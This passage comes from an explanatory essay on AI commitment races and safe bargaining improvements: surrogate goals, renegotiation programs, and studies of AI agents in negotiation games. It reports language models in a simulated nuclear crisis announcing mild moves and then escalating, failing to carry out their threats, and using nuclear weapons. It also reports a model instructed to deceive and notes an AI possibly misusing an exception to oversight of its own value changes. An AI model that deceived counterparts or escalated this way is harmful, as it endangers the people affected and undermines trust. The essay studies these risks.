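The rival will switch threats only if the new one works as well, so the AI must be as likely to give in to the new threat as to a threat against the grid that is equally credible and equally burdensome for the rival to carry out. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests having the AI care very slightly more about the new goal than the old one, to give the rival a reason to switch. It also notes that a binding policy for responding to each kind of threat would have the same effect without changing the AI's values.

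*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that the AI's bargaining position gets worse if the rival loses less by carrying out the new threat. Suppose that if they don't settle, the rival is certain to carry out its threat, and the target then loses T and the rival loses C. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes (T − R)(C + R), where R is the ransom, so R = (T − C)/2. If T is 60 and C is 20, the target pays 20. If the rival loses only 10 by publishing the number, the target pays 25.

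The AI could correct for this by giving in less readily to threats that require few resources, if it knew how few they required. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann considers private information one of the two main obstacles to surrogate goals, because at least one side will usually be unsure how attractive the different threats are.

Two agents can instead agree to bargain as before and, if they fail, to accept the result of a simulated war. In the earlier example, two states have even chances of winning a territory worth 100, and fighting would leave each 10 worse off, so a real war is worth 40 to each. A simulated war with the same odds is worth 50. But a state that would accept an offer of 45 to avoid a real war would reject it if failure led only to a simulated one. The states therefore also have to commit to bargaining as if the war would be real.

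### Renegotiating after a clash

A renegotiation program combines an ordinary bargaining program with a proposal for what to do if bargaining fails. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what their ordinary programs would do against each other. If the outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. In every other case, it follows its ordinary program.

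The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents bargaining over the values of a successor AI. Agent 1 demands a 50% share. Agent 2 demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. Both also propose that if they fail to agree, each will try to take over without using any doomsday device. They still make their original demands, fail to agree and fight, but the fight is much less destructive.

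The similar-looking program that Bob considered earlier opened with a demand for 60% and dropped to 40% after a clash, so Alice could exploit it by demanding 60%. DiGiovanni explains that a renegotiation program avoids this because it makes its offer only if the other side would have made the same demand without the offer.

Suppose Bob's program demands 60 but offers to renegotiate to a fallback if the two demands clash. If Alice's program would have asked for 40 without that offer, and asks for 60 only because of it, Bob's program withdraws the offer. The demands then clash, and Alice gets nothing instead of 40. If her program would have demanded 60 anyway, the offer stands, and the fallback leaves both of them better off than the clash would have. The fallback doesn't have to be a concession to Alice's demand. It might give each of them 40, or replace a war with a less harmful one.

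### A safer game of Chicken

Changing only the outcome of a clash can change how agents bargain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving the other outcomes as well, so the incentives stay the same. In their version of Chicken, a payoff of v becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
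| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Before driving, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them at the same time, and then do what they promised for that pair of answers. In both the original game and this one, daring is the better choice for a player who thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other will dare. The players should therefore make the same choices as before, and no outcome is worse for either of them.

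The extra points come from a third option, Concede, which only player 2 has. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 points and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would never do this without getting something in return, because swerving always gives player 2 more. But conceding raises the total from 6 points to 8, and player 1 can promise to give player 2 some of the 8. For example, if player 1 wrote "dare" and player 2 wrote "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives player 2 3 of the points, so player 1 ends up with 5 and player 2 with 3.

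If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which averages −2 points each. The risk of a crash is there because if they instead shared the 8 points whenever both wrote "dare", each would get 4 and both would always write it.

The players must be able to bind themselves jointly before they play, pay each other without loss, and run a lottery that both trust. Agents in a commitment race may lack these abilities. The players also need something like Concede. Without it, every outcome totals 6 except the crash, which totals less.

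The same obstacle arises when two agents divide a pie and can either insist on 60 or give way. Splits of 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 all use the whole pie, so neither agent can get more unless the other gets less. A straight-line formula that leaves 40, 50 and 60 unchanged also leaves zero unchanged. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem, payments between the agents can't produce a safe improvement here.

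Under one proposal, the agents promise never to waste the pie and to give all of it to an outsider if both insist. They sell the outsider this right in advance. If the outsider thinks each agent has a 20% chance of insisting, the right gives a 4% chance of receiving the 100-point pie, so it is worth 4 points. Each agent gets 2 points from the sale whatever happens, so their incentives don't change. The outsider must not influence how the agents play, and the agents must not learn the price until afterwards, because the price could affect their beliefs about each other.

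To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, and counted how many had a safe improvement.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Written choices, with payments between players | 46.3% |
| Written choices, with promises to destroy some of one's own payoff | 10.6% |
| Written choices alone | 9.0% |
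| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| New instructions for representatives, as with the two parliaments | 6.4% |

Payments make a large difference, although in 33% of all the games they allowed only one player to do better. The random games had no particular structure, so a method can work in nearly half of them and still fail in every game about dividing a fixed pie, as this one does.

### When agents prefer to renegotiate

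An improvement only helps if the agents agree to take part, and Alice may refuse because she fears that Bob will bargain harder once he knows she has a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, she does at least as well by offering to renegotiate as by not offering. This holds whatever program she would otherwise have used, so it also closes the gap that Oesterheld found in the argument about the parliaments.

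The theorem assumes that the agents submit their programs independently, that each program can read the other's code perfectly, and that both agents know all the payoffs. The agents can be badly wrong about each other's programs, so the theorem doesn't rely on the usual equilibrium assumption. But it requires that neither agent expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs don't end up renegotiating, Bob's must treat Alice's exactly as it would have treated her ordinary program.

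Suppose Alice adds an offer to renegotiate to her favourite program. If Bob's program never renegotiates, it responds to her as before, so she gets the same result. If it renegotiates but proposes a different improvement, both programs act as they would have without the offer. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as before. She therefore can't lose by adding the offer, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents who expect to lose nothing by renegotiating will choose to.

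The proposals still have to match. The paper's solution is to let each program list many acceptable fallbacks and vary the list depending on the other program. If some outcomes appear on both lists, a fixed rule picks one that no other shared outcome improves on.

In the game where agents insist on 60 or give way, the least either agent can get without wasting any of the pie is 40, which it gets by giving way when the other insists. If both insist, Alice can add to her list every outcome that gives Bob exactly 40 and her between 40 and 60. Bob could have had 40 by giving way, so this addition gives him no reason to hold out. Bob can likewise add every outcome that gives Alice exactly 40 and him between 40 and 60. Both additions include the outcome in which each gets 40, so the agents can always fall back on it, and neither is worse off than if it had given way.

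Alice has a reason not to add more outcomes to her list. If it also included an even split, Bob might remove the outcome that gives her 60 and him 40 from his own list, hoping to get 50, and she would lose the result she likes best.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the theorem can't guarantee more than this floor. Even if the agents renegotiate over many rounds and every round must improve on the last result, each agent may believe that the other will eventually concede nearly everything. Both then make tiny concessions while they wait, and they finish barely above the floor.

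### The floor for small and large overlaps

The table compares the floor with what each agent gets if both retaliate at a rate of 0.5, as in the 2025 essay's example.

| Demands | All-or-nothing rule | Retaliation at a rate of 0.5 | Renegotiation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 51 | 0 | 47 | 49 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Renegotiation saves each agent only 2 more points than moderate retaliation for demands of 51, but 20 more for demands of 60. It is therefore most useful when the overlap is large, which is where graded retaliation works worst.

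These floors apply only if the choice is between insisting on one particular demand and giving way to it. In the Nash demand game, an agent can demand any share. Giving Bob everything and Alice nothing wastes none of the pie, so the least she can get without waste is zero. A clash that leaves both with nothing is already at that floor, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

The theorem can still help if a clash would be worse than surrender. If war would leave each of two states with a loss of 50, and giving up the whole territory would leave a state at zero, renegotiation guarantees both at least zero. Renegotiation is therefore better at preventing catastrophes than ordinary waste. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes a similar point about mutually assured destruction, which both sides will avoid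 if they would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

### Whether cheaper failure invites larger demands

Armstrong's solution gives each agent what the other's demand leaves over, which here equals the floors of 49 and 40. That solution lets an agent demand 70% without risk, and renegotiation has the same problem if agents choose their demands with the fallback in mind.

In the game with demands of 60, insisting was originally better only for an agent that thought the other was less than 20% likely to insist. With a fallback of 40, an agent gets 40 if the other insists, whether or not it gives way itself. If the other gives way, the agent gets 60 by insisting and 50 by giving way. Insisting is now better unless the agent is certain that the other will insist.

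Suppose each agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will insist. Without a fallback, both give way and get 50, but with one, both insist and get 40. The fallback would have helped them if their demands had stayed the same, but it led both to insist, which left them worse off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that could limit this effect. One is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the improvement. Bob therefore does not face a harsher demand because he joined. Renegotiation programs satisfy this condition in the 2024 model, because the agents choose their programs independently and each program's demand comes from its ordinary part.

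Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. Alice meets only the weaker condition if she demands 60 from everyone because she expects most of them to offer a fallback, but would have demanded 50 from someone she knew had none. If she then meets a Bob who demands 50 and never renegotiates, they clash over 10 points. They would have split the pie evenly if nobody had invented fallbacks.

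The Center is unsure whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The case for participation independence is simpler, since it ensures that an agent can't weaken its bargaining position by joining. But the two agents who moved from 50 points each to 40 also satisfied participation independence, because they insisted whether or not the other side took part. Only foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition, would have protected them.

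Agents can come closer to meeting the stricter condition if whoever chooses the demand still has something to lose from a clash. The two commissions in the desert dispute have to treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. In the safer game of Chicken, the players still lose enough by daring together that the threshold stays at one in six. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before it chooses its demands has a real reason to avoid provoking threats against that goal. If it chooses its demands first, knowing that future threats won't harm anything it currently cares about, it has less reason for restraint.

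### Different improvements and different timing

Agents may also disagree about how to make failed bargaining less harmful. Suppose Alice has a 70% chance of winning a war over a territory. She might accept a lottery in place of the war only if it gives her the same chance, while Bob insists on equal odds. Both might prefer either lottery to the war, but if neither gives way, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it repeats the original bargaining problem at a later stage.

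Lists of acceptable fallbacks solve part of this problem, because they guarantee the floor even if the agents disagree about everything above it. The agents still need a common rule for choosing between outcomes that appear on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the agents have little reason to fight over this rule, because an agent that dislikes it can adjust its list to compensate. Choosing the rule is therefore more like agreeing on a shared programming language than bargaining over the outcome.

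However, the guarantee can give Bob a reason to demand more. In the paper's algorithm, Alice's program offers the floor to any program that renegotiates in the required format, so Bob has less to lose by removing moderate outcomes from his list. He might otherwise have accepted an even split for fear of getting nothing, but now he can hold out for 60, knowing that he will get at least 40. The theorem assumes that agents don't expect this response, but Bob seems to have a good reason for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the algorithm needs reworking. The likely remedy is to offer the floor only to programs that don't shorten their lists because of the offer, though nobody has yet formally confirmed that this works.

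Another objection is that some agents may respond to simple signs instead of reading the other side's whole program. An agent that has opted out of renegotiation might see the use of renegotiation as a sign of softness and demand more from anyone who uses it. The agent might even avoid looking more closely, since knowing more about the other side could make the agent itself easier to exploit.

Offering a fallback can also hurt an agent that commits first. Suppose Alice publishes her program first, and it insists on 60 with a fallback of 40. Bob gets 40 whether he gives way or insists, so he has nothing to lose by insisting. If he does, Alice gets 40 instead of 60. She would have done better to offer no fallback, or to offer one only if Bob would have insisted anyway. Offering to renegotiate may also reveal something about the agent that moves first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that,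 in its unpublished work, the main argument for renegotiation doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but the Center wants to check this more carefully.

### When nobody can check what the other would have done

To make the fallback depend on whether Bob would have insisted anyway, Alice has to find out how he would have responded to a program without a fallback. In a program game, she can work this out from his code. She can't do this if Bob is a government or a company, and perhaps not if he is an AI whose decisions are too complicated to predict. If she guesses wrong, she may reward Bob for raising his demand or refuse a fallback that would have helped them both.

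Surrogate goals may need less information. If Bob gives his AI a new goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, Alice might only have to verify the change of goal and the handover. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not yet established whether this would be enough.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for promises that others can check afterwards. In one of their examples, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part with its navy or with an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they get 2 each, and if both send their navies, they go to war.

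The countries write down their choices and reveal them together, as in the safer game of Chicken, and then carry out lotteries over real actions. The lotteries turn a payoff of v into 0.6v + 2. A country that would have got 5 still gets 5, one that would have got 0 gets 2, and two countries that both choose announcements get 3.2 each instead of 2. They need no payments, because the lotteries include claims to the entire route that neither country would make by default but that raise their combined payoff.

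Anyone can see whether the countries did what the lottery required, so a court or concern for their reputations could hold them to it without anyone knowing how they reached their decisions. Instructing a representative to dislike a harmless clash as much as a war works only if others can see that the representative really has that preference. But the countries have to agree on the lotteries before either binds itself to a claim, so two AIs that have already locked in their demands can't use this method unless those commitments allow it.

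### How early choices could rule these improvements out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, since these make everyone better off, but it isn't certain they will. An AI might commit early to a crude rule that prevents this, such as ignoring every proposal that depends on the other side's commitment.

People could make the same mistake on an AI's behalf. Suppose developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against its drifting away from what they intended. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI that could decide for itself what counts as a surrogate goal could misuse it.

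An early choice can also give others a reason to refuse an improvement that is still possible. If Alice's developers raise her demands because they expect fallbacks to limit the harm from clashes, Bob may decline to take part to avoid encouraging such demands. Both sides are then left with the larger demands and without the protection that prompted them. An agent could also lose the option of using surrogate goals by settling its demands first, if surrogate goals work only when adopted before other bargaining commitments.

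Telling AIs to postpone all commitments wouldn't solve this. The Center warns that this could delay the commitments that make these improvements possible, and an agent that waits may find that its rival has already committed. The Center is therefore developing tests for narrower errors, such as a model recommending an irreversible commitment without considering the alternatives. It also hopes to give AI developers a checklist of choices that could rule out safe improvements, though it accepts that a checklist may do little against the pressure of a commitment race.

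## What AI systems do when their commitments clash

The theory of renegotiation assumes that agents read each other's programs accurately and choose their own carefully, but real AI systems may do neither. Researchers first studied this problem in small learning agents, whose training fixed how they would bargain, and later in language models.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that each train a bargaining system without consulting the other. Each system learns to reach the outcome that scores best on some measure of collective welfare, but the companies may have picked different measures.

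In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between B and S. If both choose B, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, they get nothing. An agent trained to maximize the total plays B, and one trained to favour equality plays S, so when the two meet, neither gets anything. Under the Nash solution, the agents would instead choose between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see.

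In the earlier shared-machine example, agents with different ideas of fairness clashed only if each held the view that favoured itself. In this game, they also clash if each holds the view that favours the other. If agent 1 generously plays S and agent 2 generously plays B, both get nothing. Disagreement about fairness therefore looks more harmful in this game than it would be when dividing a pie.

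In a second game, agents can also punish each other. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefits one agent more than the other. Each can also take certain coins alone. If the goal is equality, the disadvantaged agent should sometimes take coins alone, but an agent that aims only to maximize the total benefit may treat this as cheating and punish it.

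Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents from 0, when cooperation failed, to 1, for the best possible result on at least one of the measures. Two agents that both maximized total payoff scored 0.82. When one such agent was paired with an agent that also cared about equality, the score fell to 0.12. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

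More flexible agents did better. A flexible agent starts with one measure from a list of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, it picks again from its list instead of punishing the partner. With a flexible partner, the agent that maximized the total scored 0.69. In the game with B and S, pairs failed only when their lists had no measure in common.

But others can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either measure will follow whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. A developer who expects its agent to meet flexible ones therefore has a reason to make it inflexible, and if two developers do this, their agents will clash.

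The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, two agents that each cooperate perfectly with a copy of themselves can still punish each other forever when paired. This is much like the war Kokotajlo imagined between two AGIs with different ideas of bullying.

These experiments come fairly close to two binding demands that overlap, because training fixed each inflexible agent's rule before it met the other. The results show how much damage a clash can do. But because the researchers chose the rules, they provide little evidence about whether AI systems would choose to bind themselves to incompatible demands.

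### Plans that bind only if everyone accepts

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), learning agents decide what to commit to. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and accepts or rejects the combined plan. The plan is binding if they all accept it; otherwise, they all act freely.

In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, the agents learned to propose and accept cooperation, for a total loss of 2. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting and lost 4 in total, as did agents that could offer each other payments. A mediator that tried to maximize the group's total came second.

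In another game, one agent can gain 2 points only if the other loses 1, so no single round can benefit both. Agents that could commit several rounds ahead learned to take turns, which earns each an average of half a point per round. Without commitments, self-interested agents get nothing. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans. That version of the training also penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no agreement.

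Two binding demands can't clash under this protocol. If two agents each propose to take 60% of a pie, they can't carry out the combined plan, so neither is bound and they still have to divide the pie. The protocol protects them only if they can't bind themselves in some other way, a weakness it shares with the Boomerang protocol.

Language models can also write agreements of this sort. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests agents that negotiate their own contracts in a bargaining task. It finds that models of various sizes perform poorly when the agents' positions are asymmetric. Reasonable rules of fairness give different answers in such cases, which may be why the models had trouble, but there could be other reasons.

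### Programs written by language models

A program game requires agents to understand each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to say whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

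That is impressive but short of the perfect accuracy that the theory of renegotiation assumes. The models also made more mistakes about strategies that involve chance, which could make random refusal a less effective deterrent. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the open model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code before acting. After every ten moves, the model received the results and could rewrite its own program. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive whenever it helped.

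The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't earn much more than those opponents. In simulations where the more successful types spread through a population, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoff displaced both.

These programs are conditional commitments because each one controlled the agent's next ten moves whatever the opponent's program did. But two agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without settling who gets the larger share, so the experiment doesn't test overlapping demands.

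Many AI systems don't run on short, readable programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. An approximate reading might be enough to recognize a cooperative partner but not to distinguish a demand for 50% from one for 51%.

### Threats and concessions in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes Project Kahn, a simulation in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

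On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed each option on a scale that went up to 1,000, and counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points.

| Model | Did what it announced | Went further | Did less |
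|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time when it chose a mild action. When it chose a very aggressive action, it had announced something milder 60% of the time. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of the difference could come from grouping the turns by the action chosen, because few announcements could be more aggressive than the most aggressive actions.

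The models also made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn in 27% of cases, but it is hard to tell whether the threats caused this without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they hadn't been threatened. The 27% figure also doesn't measure how often the models carried out their threats. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back up its threats, and that opponents learned to discount them.

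No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

The rules of the simulation help explain this. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Surrender ended the game, but the two sides could not end it with an agreed division. Several scenarios also included warnings that a leader who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. In one game, Claude escalated sharply after reasoning that rivals everywhere would see that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". A model that refuses to concede under these rules might still accept a 49% share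 if the two sides could agree on a split.

### Do models choose moderate demands?

None of these studies let a language model bind itself to a share of a pie, so they provide no direct evidence of how much a model would demand. The students in Jena settled on about half, but in a setting that favoured agreement.

Payne's results suggest that a model's restraint can depend heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a model that seems restrained in a negotiation without time pressure might ask for much more when it has one last chance to commit.

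Kimi K2's behavior also depended on its instructions. It wrote defensive programs when told to avoid deception and looked for weaknesses to exploit when told to deceive. A company's instructions may therefore determine what an AI demands when it bargains for the company. Zhu and colleagues' learning agents, which pursued only their own payoffs, would accept a plan that let them defect while the other side cooperated.

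Pairing a model with a copy of itself didn't reliably produce restraint. In Payne's simulation, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. The copies played leaders with different personalities and military strengths, so they had less reason to act alike than two identical programs with the same information.

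### Do they retaliate in proportion?

In the simulated crises, the models usually moved up Payne's scale of aggressiveness step by step, but with a deadline approaching, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes made very large jumps. The simulations don't provide a retaliation rate, and the scale doesn't measure harm. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is at 125 and a limited nuclear strike is at 450, but that doesn't mean the strike is 3.6 times as harmful.

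Accidents made proportionate responses harder. Once a side was taking nuclear-level actions, the simulation would sometimes replace its choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew the change was accidental. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way after choosing a less extreme action. An opponent that responded in proportion to what it saw would have been responding to an attack GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen.

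Stastny and colleagues' agents, which calculated how long to punish a partner for cheating, also misjudged the other side. When the agents estimated the gain from cheating by simulating many steps ahead, the estimates were so noisy that the agents detected cheating where there was none. Even after the researchers switched to a simpler estimate, the agents punished partners who were following a different idea of fairness.

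Kimi K2 had more freedom in how to retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, its programs became simpler over time, and versions of tit for tat worked well for the agents. Tit for tat answers each defection with one of its own, so it doesn't raise the level of retaliation, though a single defection can still lead to repeated retaliation.

*M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in games that mix cooperation and conflict, records how often models retaliate and forgive in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Since a player can only cooperate or defect, the test can't measure how hard a model retaliates. To estimate the rate k, an experimenter would have to vary the size of each model's shortfall and let the model choose how much of the other side's share to destroy.

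### Do they think of conditional commitments unprompted?

In most of these experiments, the researchers built conditional commitments into the setup. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told Kimi K2 to write a program that receives the opponent's code. Payne's simulation prompted each model for a conditional statement on every turn, so the 285 threats don't show that models would think of making threats on their own. Under Zhu and colleagues' protocol, every commitment automatically depends on the other agents' consent.

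Kimi K2 could read its opponent's code, but its programs analysed that code most in the first round and less as the game went on. Later, the model mainly looked at how the opponent had behaved and rewrote its own program in response. That works if there is always another round, but an agent that binds itself once can't rewrite its program after a clash.

In a more direct test, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to put models in situations where a safe Pareto improvement is clearly advisable and see whether they suggest one. It also wants to know whether models look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment, and whether they go along with a user who asks for a commitment that could rule out such improvements. In other tests, it will check whether models understand the idea, make clear errors in reasoning about it, or are overconfident about questions that experts still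 dispute.

The agenda gives a preliminary example and describes a series of increasingly realistic tests. The tests would begin with ordinary chat, then cover negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then use richer environments, including Payne's simulation. The Center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and isn't sure how much it can learn about later models from today's.

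The Center's researchers have so far found only anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. The Center also hopes to improve models' behaviour by giving them such material in advance. If this works, it will show that models can use the idea when given it, which is easier than coming up with it during a negotiation.

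### Why simulated threats may not predict binding ones

In Payne's simulation, a model could threaten anything and then do something else on the same turn. A binding commitment removes that option. A model that often bluffs might threaten more cautiously if it were told that software would carry out its threats, or it might keep making the same threats and be bound to actions it would not otherwise have taken. GPT-5.2's 241 threats would have been far more dangerous if they had all been binding.

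Models may also misjudge what they can promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they cannot do. For example, an agent with no memory between conversations might promise to check on something next week. A threat the agent cannot carry out isn't credible to anyone who knows how the agent works, but an opponent who doesn't may give in or prepare to retaliate.

The setting may have encouraged aggression too. Payne's leaders resembled those of the early Cold War, and the instructions described one as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. In one scenario, the instructions stated that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the framing can't have determined what they did. That is a good reason to think the models differ, but the framing could still have made all three more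 aggressive than they would be in a commercial negotiation.

The 21 games are also too few, in Payne's view, for statistical confidence in every finding, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

Experimenters can penalize a model for breaking its commitments without making them fully binding. In one M3-BENCH task, both players put down a deposit before they start to cooperate, and a player that breaks the agreement loses its deposit. This resembles the penalty for backing down in Muthoo's model, and would show whether models become more cautious when they face a penalty for breaking their word. The Center's planned negotiations through subagents could resemble a commitment race even more closely, as long as a model can't change a subagent's instructions after learning the other side's demands.
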